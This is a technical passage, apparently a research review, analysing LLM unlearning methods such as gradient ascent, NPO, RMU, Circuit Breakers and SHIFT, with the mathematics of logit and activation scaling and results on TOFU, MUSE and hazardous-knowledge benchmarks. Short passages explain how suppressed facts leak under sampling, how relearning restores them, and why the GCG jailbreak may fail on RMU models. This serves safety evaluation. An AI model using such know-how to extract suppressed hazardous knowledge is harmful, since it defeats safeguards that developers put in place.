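Here $\mathbf{e}_y$ puts all its weight on the target token, and $\mathbf{q}$ is the model's current distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Training lowers the average log-probability under this mixture while treating $\mathbf{q}$ as a constant. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B was $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$.

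This penalizes alternatives less than it appears to. Let $S$ be the total probability of the $k$ most likely tokens. On free logits, a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of a competing token $v$ among them by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{S}\right).$$

A competitor's logit falls only if $S$ is smaller than $\lambda$. If the ten most likely tokens hold 95% of the probability, each competitor still gets 79% of the upward push that GA would give it. If they hold all of it, BS-T's gradient is GA's gradient times 0.8. The likely alternatives reportedly fell steadily under BS-T, so most of that drop probably came from shared weights or the retain term.

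The sequence-level version, BS-S, deals with the problem more directly by sampling several answers from the current model for each forget question and adding them to the forget set. If the model samples "She mainly writes in English", the loss now has a term for "English" after "She mainly writes in".

The table gives the researchers' aggregate TOFU scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, and higher is better.

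| Share of authors to forget | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained without the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The gain over NPO is clear at 5% and 1% but almost disappears at 10%, the setting the paper's examples of paraphrases come from. At 10%, NPO's forgetting score was already within 0.01 of the retrained model's on all three model sizes. One of the score's four components is the probability of a paraphrased answer, so if paraphrases leaked as widely as the paper suggests, NPO's score would probably have been further from the retrained model's.

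In an ablation that tests the idea more directly, the researchers added sampled answers to the forget set under four losses, again at 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. The aggregate score rose from 0.50 to 0.52 for GA with a retain term, from 0.52 to 0.54 for a weighted form of GA, and from 0.63 to 0.64 for BS-T. It stayed at 0.63 for NPO. Squeezing may well occur, but countering it barely improved the overall score in this setting.

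The results on other benchmarks are mixed. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, BS-S brought Zephyr-7B down to 26% and 27% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. The unlearned model scored 54% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 44% for NPO and 58% for the original model. On the Harry Potter books, both versions cut verbatim and factual recall to zero, which is too low because a model that never trained on the books scored 0.14 and 0.30. The score for retained knowledge also fell from 0.69 to 0.39.

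BS-S also needs more computing resources. Its memory use grows with the number of sampled answers, and using more than five required more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. BS-T trains about as fast as simpler methods. Both methods are sensitive to $\lambda$, which the researchers say usually needs tuning for each model and dataset.

The answers can also get worse. Under BS-T, the model answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in "the Taiwanese dialect", which replaces the fact with an invented one. Under BS-S, it answered that she writes in "her commonplace language" and then produced nonsense. Under both methods, it still confirmed, when asked, that Aysha Al-Hashim's books exist in many languages other than English.

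### Is the fact still there?

A paraphrase can become more likely for reasons unrelated to whether the model knows the fact. Suppose the training answer has a probability of 90%, the true paraphrase "She writes in English" has 4%, and the false answer "She writes in Mandarin" has 0.4%. If unlearning removes the training answer and changes nothing else, the other two become ten times more likely, at 40% and 4%, but the ratio between them is still ten to one. If the model had lost the fact, this ratio should have moved toward that of a model that had never read about the author.

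*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* groups answers by likelihood, not by whether they are true, and assumes that likely answers mean much the same as the original. Its curves therefore can't show whether paraphrases inherit the lost probability.

A model not trained on facts about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might still guess that she writes in English, so that answer is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. "The Village That Vanished" is much stronger evidence, because a model could hardly guess this exact title and it appeared in a sentence built differently from the training answer. For that fact at least, unlearning seems to have suppressed a particular wording and left the knowledge in place.

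The absence of a paraphrase from a model's answers wouldn't show that a fact is gone either. The researchers generated answers by always choosing the most likely token, which they call stricter than sampling, but it is less strict for unlikely leaks. If a model reveals a fact in 5% of sampled answers, always choosing the top token may never show it, but someone who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. *Leak@$k$* (2025) illustrates how such a leak can happen. Once sampling picks the first token of a sensitive answer, the model becomes much more confident about the tokens that follow.

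In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which they define as matching a model retrained without the data. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. Leaked paraphrases show that even suppression is incomplete.

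Anyone who tested only the final GA model would find no paraphrases and might wrongly conclude that GA avoids squeezing. The early curves show the same rise in likely answers under both losses. The later fall under GA came as the model lost the ability to answer anything, perhaps partly because its logits had grown so large, so it isn't evidence that GA erased the facts. A relearning test on early and late versions of the same model could show whether the collapse removed anything the early phase had left, but the paper doesn't include one.

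## Changing the size of the logits

A model can also make the target less likely without changing how the tokens rank. Suppose the logits at one position are a scale $s$ times a fixed pattern, $z_v = s\,u_v$. A smaller scale flattens the probabilities and a larger one sharpens them. Sampling temperature works the same way, since a temperature of $T$ divides every logit by $T$.

The target's log-probability is $s u_t - \log \sum_v e^{s u_v}$, so it changes with the scale at the rate

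$$\frac{d \log p_t}{ds} = u_t - \sum_v p_v u_v.$$

The sum is the average of the pattern, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Shrinking the logits makes the target less likely if its value is above this average, and growing them makes it less likely if its value is below.

The table shows both cases for a vocabulary of three tokens with the pattern 3, 2, 0. The loss is $-\log p_t$, which gradient ascent (GA) is meant to raise.

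| Scale | Target has 3: probability | Loss | Target has 2: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.10 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.60 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.35 | 26% | 1.35 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 10.0 |

When the target is the most likely token, shrinking the logits can lower its probability no further than one divided by the vocabulary size, because at a scale of zero all tokens are equally likely. That limit is 33% here but 0.003% with the 30,002 tokens of the Paris example, so the loss there could still reach about 10.3.

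When the target is second, growing the logits can raise the loss without limit. At large scales, the loss is roughly the scale times the original gap between the competitor's logit and the target's, which is 1 here. The competitor is ahead at every scale, so a model that always picks the top token gives the same answer at scales of 1, 3 and 10, while its loss on the target rises from 1.35 to 10. The higher forget loss here doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten. Shrinking the logits is just as superficial. In the Paris example, where every logit fell to 41% of its size, a user could recover the original probabilities by setting the temperature to 0.41.

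### When the direction switches

Multiplying the derivative by $s$ gives a simpler test:

$$s\,\frac{d \log p_t}{ds} = \log p_t + H, \qquad H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, the average loss it would have if the next token were drawn from them. Shrinking the logits lowers the target's probability when the target's loss is below $H$, and growing them lowers it when the loss is above $H$.

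When "Paris" has 97% of the probability, its loss of 0.03 is below the entropy of about 0.40, so shrinking the logits lowers its probability. Once "Lyon" has 99%, the loss on "Paris" is 4.6, well above the entropy of about 0.06, and making all the logits 10% larger would cut "Paris" from 1% to about 0.6%. A single GA run could therefore push the logits to shrink at first and grow later.

A small change of scale may also raise the loss on the retain set only slightly. Ordinary training presumably leaves the logits at roughly the scale that gives the lowest loss on ordinary text, and near that minimum the loss barely changes. The increase grows with the square of the change in scale, so large changes still raise the loss a lot. The argument is weaker for TOFU, where the model has memorized the retain answers as thoroughly as the forget answers, so shrinking the logits would hurt both from the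 start.

### What final normalization allows

The final normalization cancels the length of the last hidden state, so training has to change the scale of the logits in other ways. It can change the scale for all texts by scaling the normalization's learned weights or the unembedding, or for only some texts by adding a component to the hidden state that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

To see how, write the hidden state as $a + b$, where $a$ produces the logits and $b$ is perpendicular to $a$ and has no effect on them. If the normalization's weights are all equal, $b$ multiplies the logits by

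$$\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}}.$$

A component $b$ that is 2.2 times as long as $a$ would shrink the logits to 41% of their original size. Removing $b$ entirely only restores that size, so changing $b$ can't make the logits grow indefinitely. The normalized vector has a fixed length, so the logits can grow without limit only if the normalization's weights or the unembedding grow.

Language models already contain neurons that work this way. These "entropy neurons" rescale the residual stream, which changes the entropy of the output a lot and the ranking of the tokens very little. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies them by how much of their output falls in directions that the unembedding barely uses, and finds them in several model families besides GPT-2.

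*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), which calls them confidence neurons, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run without normalization layers. The neurons kept their unusually large weights but could no longer regulate confidence through normalization. Neither paper studies unlearning, but GA could in principle suppress forget text by making these neurons more active on it, probably with a fairly small change to the weights.

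### Why gradient ascent doesn't stop

The GA loss has no minimum, and its push on the target's logit grows as the target becomes less likely. Training therefore mostly pushes down tokens that the model has already suppressed.

If two tokens start with equal logits and training changes only the gap between them, GA with a step size of 0.01 opens a gap of 9 after 1,000 steps and 99 after 10,000. Negative preference optimization (NPO) with $\beta = 1$ reaches 3.2 and then 5.9, because its gradient weight shrinks along with the target's probability.

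The theorem of Zhang and colleagues on linear and logarithmic drift is a more general version of this. They measured the drift of the parameters $\theta$ with a norm weighted by the forget examples $X$:

$$\|\theta - \theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X} = \|X(\theta - \theta_{\text{init}})\|.$$

In a logistic model, the right-hand side of the theorem is the total change in the logits on the forget set. The theorem assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the model has parameters, and that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. Neither NPO nor GA has a finite end point, but NPO drifts so slowly that a run of normal length usually ends before NPO does much harm.

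Their experiments are consistent with this. In a synthetic classification task with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples, nearly all the methods came close to a retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, GA then kept moving away from the retrained model, even with a retain term, while NPO with a retain term drifted slowly and levelled off. On TOFU, when the task was to forget 1% of the authors, GA's forgetting score rose only until the sixth gradient step.

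### The gradient-effect analysis

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed this process in Llama-2-7B as it unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors over about 60 steps. Their gradient effect, or G-effect, is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of a performance measure, cross-entropy by default. A negative value for a set of texts means the next update will make the model worse on them.

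Under GA, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and on the retained data it followed a similar path at a similar size. The retain result is more informative, because it means that each step did about as much harm to the retained data as to the forget set. GA's loss is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so its G-effect on the forget set is always minus the squared length of the gradient, and −350,000 corresponds to a length of about 590. The default training settings clip the gradient to a length of 1, so this large gradient didn't make the weights move hundreds of times faster.

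Wang and colleagues blame a factor of $1/p$ in the GA gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_t = \frac{1}{p_t}\, \nabla_\theta\, p_t.$$

The factor $1/p_t$ grows without limit as the target becomes unlikely, but it can't make the gradient on the logits explode by itself. If the logits are treated as free parameters, the derivative of $p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$. Multiplying by $1/p_t$ leaves $1-p_t$, which never exceeds 1. Without $1/p_t$, the gradient would shrink toward zero as the target became unlikely. A gradient norm of 590 must therefore come from the rest of the network, or from summing over many tokens whose gradients point the same way.

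The G-effect was largest in the first 11 layers and fell close to zero late in training, except in the unembedding, where it stayed large. They infer that the unembedding scales its outputs to reduce a loss with no lower bound. This is plausible, because unlimited growth of the logits has to come from the final weights. But the unembedding would also get a persistent gradient if a constant push on the target's logit changed only the target's row, so the result can't distinguish a change of scale from an ordinary fall in one logit. Under NPO, the unembedding's G-effect was negligible.

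### What researchers have measured

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* gives the most direct evidence that logits grow. Under plain GA, the margin of the forget tokens fell toward minus infinity, and the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps. Such a margin requires very large differences between logits, but the target's logit could have fallen on its own while the others kept their usual spread.

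*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) gives indirect support for the sign rule. Luong and Chen moved a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B halfway back toward its weights before fine-tuning, then retrained it briefly on the retain set. After they extrapolated the change to a full step, the log-probability of the correct tokens fell by 1.5 per token on the forget set and rose by 0.96 per token for authors the model had never seen. They attribute the rise to a loss of overconfidence. The rule predicts this, since the model is often confidently wrong about unfamiliar authors and flattening its predictions helps the right answer. But the experiment changed all the weights rather than a single scale, and the fall on the forget set also reflects some real forgetting.

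Some evidence suggests that unlearning does more than rescale the logits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that the order of the most likely tokens was different after unlearning, which a pure change of scale can't cause.

A proper test would record the logits at the same forget-set positions before and after unlearning, find the single scaling factor that best maps the old logits onto the new ones, and report how much of the fall in probability that factor explains. A short literature search turned up no such measurement. The mathematics of scaling logits is simple and exact, but how much scaling happens in real unlearning is mostly a guess.

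### Losses that can stop

The simplest fix is to shrink the push as the target token becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues do this with weighted GA, which multiplies each token's GA loss by $p_t^\alpha$. The push on free logits becomes $p_t^\alpha(1-p_t)$, which goes to zero as $p_t$ does. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of TOFU, with a retain term for every method, plain GA reduced model utility from 0.63 to 0, while weighted GA kept it at 0.62 and NPO at 0.51. Weighted GA also left less of the forget set extractable than NPO did. But it was further from a retrained model on TOFU's own comparison, with a $\log_{10}$ p-value of −25 against −12 for NPO.

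The margin loss of Di Gennaro and colleagues goes further. It switches off completely once a token's margin is low enough, so growing the logits more no longer reduces the loss. Their method, MASC, also stops training when enough tokens in a small sample of the forget set meet that condition. Shrinking the logits can still satisfy the condition. If the threshold is a probability of 0.1 among the target and ten alternatives, completely flat logits meet it, because each token then has a probability of one eleventh. In practice, the retain term should prevent anything that extreme.

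On TOFU at 10%, MASC finished in 88 seconds, compared with 307 for GA and 856 for NPO, and had higher utility than either. On the MUSE benchmark's Harry Potter books, the unlearned model's knowledge of both the forget and retain sets was close to a retrained model's. On MUSE's news articles, MASC removed too much knowledge despite its built-in stopping rule. The model's score for knowledge of the forget set fell to 19, compared with 33 for the retrained model, and its score for the retain set fell from 55 to 23.

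*CE-U* trains toward a copy of the model's own predictions with the target removed, and its push also fades as training succeeds. In the original experiments, Llama-2-7B had a utility of 0.61 after it was trained to forget 5% of TOFU, but its forgetting score of 0.002 was well below the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues count as meaningful. Luong and Chen ran CE-U with a learning rate five times higher and found a utility of 0.000 when forgetting 5% and 10% of TOFU on all three model sizes they tried. A likely reason is that the training target comes from the current model, so if an update damages the other predictions, the next target contains the same damage.

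*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the GA loss and mixes in training on harmless answers that resemble the forget text. This gives the model a target, but the forget term is still unbounded. The paper tests the method on 1% of TOFU, a mild setting where GA hasn't yet collapsed. With the best mixing rate, the forgetting score rose from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B. On Llama-2-7B, no rate improved on GA's 0.007.

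Luong and Chen argue that the loss needs an explicit target, not just a fading push. They ran several methods on 5% of TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B for 10 epochs and varied only the learning rate. The table gives privacy leakage, which is 0 for a retrained model and about −100 before unlearning. A positive value means the forget set looks less familiar to the model than unseen text.

| Method | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
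|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain term | −98 | −54 | +49 | +57 | +57 |
| NPO | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| Weighted GA | −100 | −94 | −28 | +36 | +54 |
| SHIFT | −97 | −74 | −23 | +6 | +6 |

Like GA, NPO and weighted GA pass through zero, but at higher learning rates. SHIFT, Luong and Chen's method, stays near zero. It uses the experiment with partly reversed weights to estimate what a retrained model would predict at each forget position, and trains toward that whole distribution. This target fixes the probability of every likely token, so once the model reaches it, making the logits larger or smaller increases the loss.

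SHIFT ended an average of 0.019 away from the retrained model on four forget-set measures across nine TOFU settings, compared with 0.071 for NPO. Luong and Chen chose SHIFT's training budget on one of these settings and left the other methods at their default settings, with one run each, so the gap probably overstates SHIFT's advantage somewhat. On MUSE's news articles, SHIFT still answered many questions about the forgotten material, scoring 0.57 where the retrained model scored 0.33. The method also needs the weights from before the model learned the forget set, which developers rarely have for facts learned in pretraining.

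## Making activations larger

In Llama and similar models, every attention block and every MLP block (the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer) normalizes the residual stream before using it, so the block receives the direction of the hidden state but not its length. Suppose unlearning adds a long vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$ on forget text. Subtracting $v$ from the sum would still recover $h$, but normalization divides the whole sum by its length. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, the part that came from $h$ now has length $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + \|v\|^2}$. A perpendicular component shrinks the logits by the same factor at the final normalization. This factor is also the cosine similarity between the new state and the original, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The table starts from an original vector of length 1.

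| Change to the hidden state | Total length | Original's share after normalization (cosine) | Dot product with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a perpendicular vector of length 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Add a perpendicular vector of length 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Add a perpendicular vector of length 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Add nothing and shrink the original to a tenth | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

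For example, suppose a neuron that helps produce "Paris" fires only when the France component of its input is above 0.5. Adding a vector of length 1 leaves the neuron on, but adding one of length 3 switches it off, even though the France component of the residual stream is unchanged. Later blocks still add outputs of roughly their usual size, but the long vector makes the final normalization shrink those too.

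### Losses that reward longer activations

Circuit Breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues that Sondej and Yang used as a baseline, lowers the cosine similarity between the current and original hidden states on forget text. It stops at 0, where the two are perpendicular:

$$L_{\cos} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h', h)\big).$$

Here $h'$ is the current state, $h$ is the original, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Removing the original state would make this loss small, but so would adding a large unrelated vector, as the cosine column shows. If the original stays in the sum, the cosine never quite reaches 0, so lengthening the added vector always lowers the loss a little more.

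Sondej and Yang pointed out this loophole and observed that methods driven by cosine similarity tend to increase the length, or norm, of the activations. This is the clearest reported case of training finding the solution by itself, because nothing in the loss mentions length. They compared three losses on Llama-3.1-8B and tracked the activation norm at layer 6:

- the cosine similarity between current and original activations, stopped at 0
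- the dot product between them, also stopped at 0
- the norm of the current activations.

For the same amount of unlearning, the dot product disrupted the model much less than the cosine did. The paper gives the results as curves and discusses only these two losses in the text, so it's hard to say how much the activations grew. It also doesn't show that this growth caused the extra disruption.

The dot-product column of the table shows the reason for this choice: adding a perpendicular vector of any length leaves the dot product at 1, so it doesn't lower this loss. If the activations could move freely, the gradient of the loss would be the original state $h$, and each step would only subtract a little of $h$. Stopping at 0 is important because otherwise the activation could lower the loss forever by growing in the opposite direction.

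The gradient of the cosine is different:

$$\nabla_{h'} \cos(h', h) = \frac{1}{\|h'\|}\left(\frac{h}{\|h\|} - \cos(h', h)\,\frac{h'}{\|h'\|}\right).$$

This vector is always perpendicular to $h'$. Very small steps on free activations would therefore rotate the state without lengthening it, while each larger step would lengthen it slightly. With a step size of 1, a single step makes a unit vector that has already turned by 45 degrees 22% longer.

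The gradient is also exactly zero at the start of training, when the two states are identical. The movement has to start from rounding error or some other small disturbance unrelated to the fact the model should forget.

The cosine loss lets activations grow a lot, but its gradient on free activations pushes only weakly toward growth. The growth in real models probably comes more from shared weights. A single weight change can add the same long vector to the activations of every forget text, whereas removing the original activations takes a different change for each text. Sondej and Yang didn't test this explanation.

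The dot product also has a loophole, shown in the last row. Shrinking the original state to a tenth of its length cuts the dot product by 90%, but if this happens in the residual stream, the next normalization restores the length. The norm loss has the same weakness, and at first both losses push the state in the same direction. Later, the dot-product loss stops once the part of the state along the original is gone, while the norm loss keeps shrinking whatever is left.

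Sondej and Yang's final loss mostly avoids this problem because it acts on the output of each MLP block before that output enters the residual stream:

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(m' \cdot m)}{\overline{\|m\|}^{\,2}}.$$

Here $m'$ and $m$ are the current and original outputs, and the denominator is the squared average norm of the original outputs. Without the denominator, later layers would dominate the loss because their outputs are longer. An MLP output that is half as long contributes half as much to the residual stream. Sondej and Yang leave out the marker token at the start of each text, since changing the activations there would affect all texts.

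They tested the MLP loss by unlearning hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and then retraining the model on related facts. They ran both this loss and Circuit Breakers with their procedure, which removes common components from activations and gradients before each update. With the losses applied to layers 6 to 12, accuracy after retraining was 37.4% for the MLP loss and 43.7% for Circuit Breakers. Without the procedure, accuracy for Circuit Breakers was 57.2%. The procedure therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the change of loss. The two losses also differ in two ways if this version of Circuit Breakers kept its cosine. The result gives little evidence of how much the dot product helps on its own.

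### When the designer chooses the length

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is designed to make activations longer. Its loss pulls hidden states on forget text toward the fixed vector $c\,u$, whose length $c$ the designer picks. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares an RMU model with its original on hazardous prompts. Activation norms jump at layer 8, where the loss acts, and the post attributes this to a large random "junk" vector that RMU injects.

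Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested how the choice of length affects unlearning by applying RMU to each layer of Zephyr-7B from 3 to 31 with $c$ fixed at 6.5. Up to layer 10, the forget states were naturally shorter than 6.5, their norms rose toward $c$ during training, and unlearning worked. From layer 11 onward, the states were already longer than 6.5. Their norms barely changed, the forget loss didn't converge, and unlearning was ineffective.

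Nothing in the formula prevents a long state from reaching a shorter target, so the failure needs some explanation. Suppose the state $h$ is perpendicular to $u$ and training can only add the same vector, $a\,u$, to every forget text. The forget loss is then

$$\|h + a\,u - c\,u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + (a - c)^2,$$

and the best choice is $a = c$. If $h$ has length 2 and $c$ is 6.5, this cuts the loss from 46.25 to 4, and the original state's share after normalization falls to 0.29. If $h$ has length 20, the loss falls only from 442.25 to 400, and the original keeps a share of 0.95. Its total length rises by just 5%, which matches the nearly constant norms that Dang and colleagues saw. Going further would mean cancelling the original state of each text separately, and the added vector doesn't do that.

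Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target proportional to the original length of each state:

$$L_{\text{adaptive}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big\|M_\theta(x) - \beta\,\|M_{\theta_0}(x)\|\,u\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The reported experiments used $\beta = 5$. Adding a perpendicular vector five times as long as the original would leave the original with a share of about 0.20 at any layer. Designers still have to tune $\beta$, but they no longer need a separate length for each layer.

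At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 28.8%, and Adaptive RMU lowered it to 23.7%, slightly below chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 56.8% with RMU and to 55.0% with Adaptive RMU. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU reduced biology accuracy by 15.6 points more than RMU did.

The remedy doesn't work at every depth, however. The table gives some of the results for Adaptive RMU on Llama-3-8B.

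| Layer where the loss acts | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2% | 43.9% | 62.0% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 59.7% |
| 11 | 64.9% | 32.3% | 61.3% |
| 21 | 33.7% | 28.6% | 60.8% |
| 27 | 70.0% | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| 31 | 70.4% | 43.4% | 62.1% |

Unlearning nearly failed at layer 11, worked fairly well at layer 21 and had almost no effect in the last few layers. The last layers may have failed because a longer state has a more distant target, and every run had the same 500 steps and learning rate to reach it, though that wouldn't explain the result at layer 11.

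Adaptive RMU works less well when the retain set resembles the forget set. Dang and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set in their main experiments. When they replaced it with biology and cybersecurity text from the same sources as the forget set, Adaptive RMU did almost nothing on Zephyr-7B at most layers. It reached near-guessing accuracy at layers 6 and 10, but MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%. They attribute this to overlap in vocabulary between the two sets. A network can easily add a long vector to texts that look very different from the retain set, but it seems much less able to do so selectively within one subject.

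### Does a longer vector lower confidence?

Dang and colleagues also offer a derivation to explain why RMU models give wrong or nonsensical answers. They assume that unlearning has worked so well that every forget token has the hidden state $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small normally distributed error with covariance $\eta I$. Let $g$ stand for all the layers after the one where the loss acts, $W$ for the unembedding, and $J$ for the derivative of $g$ at $c\,u$. A first-order approximation gives

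$$z \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(W g(c\,u),\; \eta\, W J J^\top W^\top\big).$$

The average logits, $W g(c\,u)$, are the same for every forget text. The question affects the answer only through the small error, so the model can't respond to what the user asked.

The argument that this lowers confidence is weaker. Dang and colleagues treat random logits as a sign of low confidence and argue that a larger $c$ makes them more random, because the variance of $c\,u$ is $c^2$ times the variance of $u$. But RMU's $u$ is fixed, so this variance doesn't describe differences between forget texts. Normalization may even reverse the effect, because an error of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. A larger $c$ should therefore make the logits more alike across texts. The formula also doesn't rule out a confident answer, since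 the fixed average could strongly favour a single token.

Their measurements do show some loss of confidence. They gave 3,260 hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions to Zephyr-7B, generated 30 tokens for each and recorded the highest logit at every step. The maximum logits were lower on average and less spread out in the RMU models than in the original. The narrower spread fits the idea of a common average better than that of growing randomness. A lower maximum logit doesn't necessarily mean a lower probability, because the other logits may have fallen too.

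Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give another argument that noise in the hidden state makes forget text less likely. If $v$ is small random noise with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in each coordinate, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(h + v)\big] \approx \ell(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \ell(h)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the forget text and the last term is the sum of its curvatures in all directions. If the loss curves upward around $h$, the noise raises it. This is a reasonable account of small disturbances, but RMU adds a large vector that is the same every time, so neither the approximation nor the zero mean applies. The same paper also tests a variant called Random Steering Vector, whose target is the original state plus a random vector of chosen length. There the original content is part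 of the target, so a model could fit the loss perfectly and still have all of it in the residual stream.

The fixed hidden state may also explain why RMU resists some jailbreaks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated attack, uses gradients to choose which tokens to change in a prompt. If every forget prompt leads to nearly the same state, changing a token barely affects the output, and the gradient is close to zero. Dang, Pham and colleagues make this argument and cite an earlier test by Li and colleagues in support. A near-zero gradient would make the attack fail even if the model still stored the hazardous facts, because it would carry no information about how to reach them.

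### Allowing only changes that shrink

To prevent drowning out, Sondej and colleagues tried two restrictions on weight updates. One blocked any update that would increase a weight's magnitude. The other blocked any update that would increase the activation immediately after the weight, but did not actively push activations down.

They list both as failed methods, which they tested mostly in the same small Pythia-14M experiments as the selective logit loss. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same project, reports that almost all the methods they tried raised the forget loss, but further training typically restored the forgotten ability almost immediately.

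Sondej and colleagues doubt that smaller weights mean less knowledge. A newly initialized network has many non-zero weights but no abilities, so weight size can't measure how much knowledge a network contains.

Shrinking weights doesn't guarantee smaller activations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs of 1 with weights 3 and −3, which gives 0. Shrinking the second weight to −1 raises the result to 2. Similarly, a network could make an activation longer by shrinking weights that used to cancel part of it. Restricting the activations prevents this, but only for the activation right after each weight. The residual stream is a sum of many outputs, and its length also depends on how they cancel.

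These negative results don't show that growth is harmless, because Sondej and colleagues didn't report whether activations grew in the unrestricted runs. If activations didn't grow, the restrictions had little to prevent. A direct test would use a cosine loss, where Sondej and Yang did see growth, and compare how quickly the knowledge returns with and without the activation restriction.

The group also tried the opposite, pushing the residual stream toward zero on forget text. A weight's update is proportional to its input activation, so activations near zero should block relearning. Ordinary backpropagation did better than this method too.

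*Stable Forgetting* (2025) limits growth differently. It trains small add-on matrices (LoRA) with gradient difference and passes their updates through a sine function, which keeps each entry within fixed bounds. When Phi-1.5B was trained to forget 10% of TOFU, the updates to the final classifier levelled off in size over 1,000 steps, whereas they grew unstably with ReLU instead of sine. This stabilizes training, but it bounds the weight updates rather than the activations, so a small weight change that responds to most forget texts could still add a long vector to the activations of all of them.

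## Pushing hidden states along one direction

The target in representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) has a direction as well as a length, and every forget text gets the same one. In general, a shift along one direction changes the hidden state for a text $x$ from $h(x)$ to

$$h'(x) = h(x) + a(x)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed unit vector in the residual stream and the number $a(x)$ sets how far the state moves. In a constant shift, $a(x)$ is the same for all texts. In a switched shift, it is large on one topic and close to zero elsewhere. Either way, $v$ contains nothing about any particular fact.

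### One vector, many answers

Suppose three prompts ask for the capitals of France, Italy and Spain. The correct tokens have logits of 14, 13 and 12, and all other tokens have 0. Unlearning adds one vector to the final hidden state, which raises the logit of "I" (as in "I don't know") by 18 and changes no other logit. If we ignore the final normalization, the probability of "Paris" falls to 1.8%, "Rome" to 0.7% and "Madrid" to 0.2%. The same vector would also suppress capitals outside the forget set. Subtracting the vector restores all three answers exactly.

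A shift earlier in the network has a similar effect. Each neuron in an MLP block takes the dot product of the hidden state with its input weights $k$, and the shift changes that product by $a(x)\,k \cdot v$. Neurons whose weights point against $v$ can therefore switch off on all the shifted texts. In Zephyr-7B, $v$ has 4,096 entries, compared with the model's roughly seven billion weights. Because the same small change works on every forget text, gradients from many of these texts can also point toward it.

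Shifting the hidden states on every input would hurt performance on the retain set, so training has to limit the shift to forget-set text. MLP blocks already provide a way to do this. The output of a block is $\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$, where $m_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. If neuron $i$ already fires on text about viruses, training only has to move $v_i$ toward $v$ to shift the hidden states on that text.

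### Splitting RMU's loss

*Forget What Comes Next* separates RMU's forget loss into a mean term and a spread term. If $z$ is the hidden state at a forget token and $\bar z$ is the average over all of them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - c\,u\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\bar z - c\,u\|^2}_{\text{mean}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|z - \bar z\|^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

This follows from writing $z - c\,u$ as $(z - \bar z) + (\bar z - c\,u)$ and squaring. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. *Forget What Comes Next* states the result for the final layer, but the identity holds at any layer.

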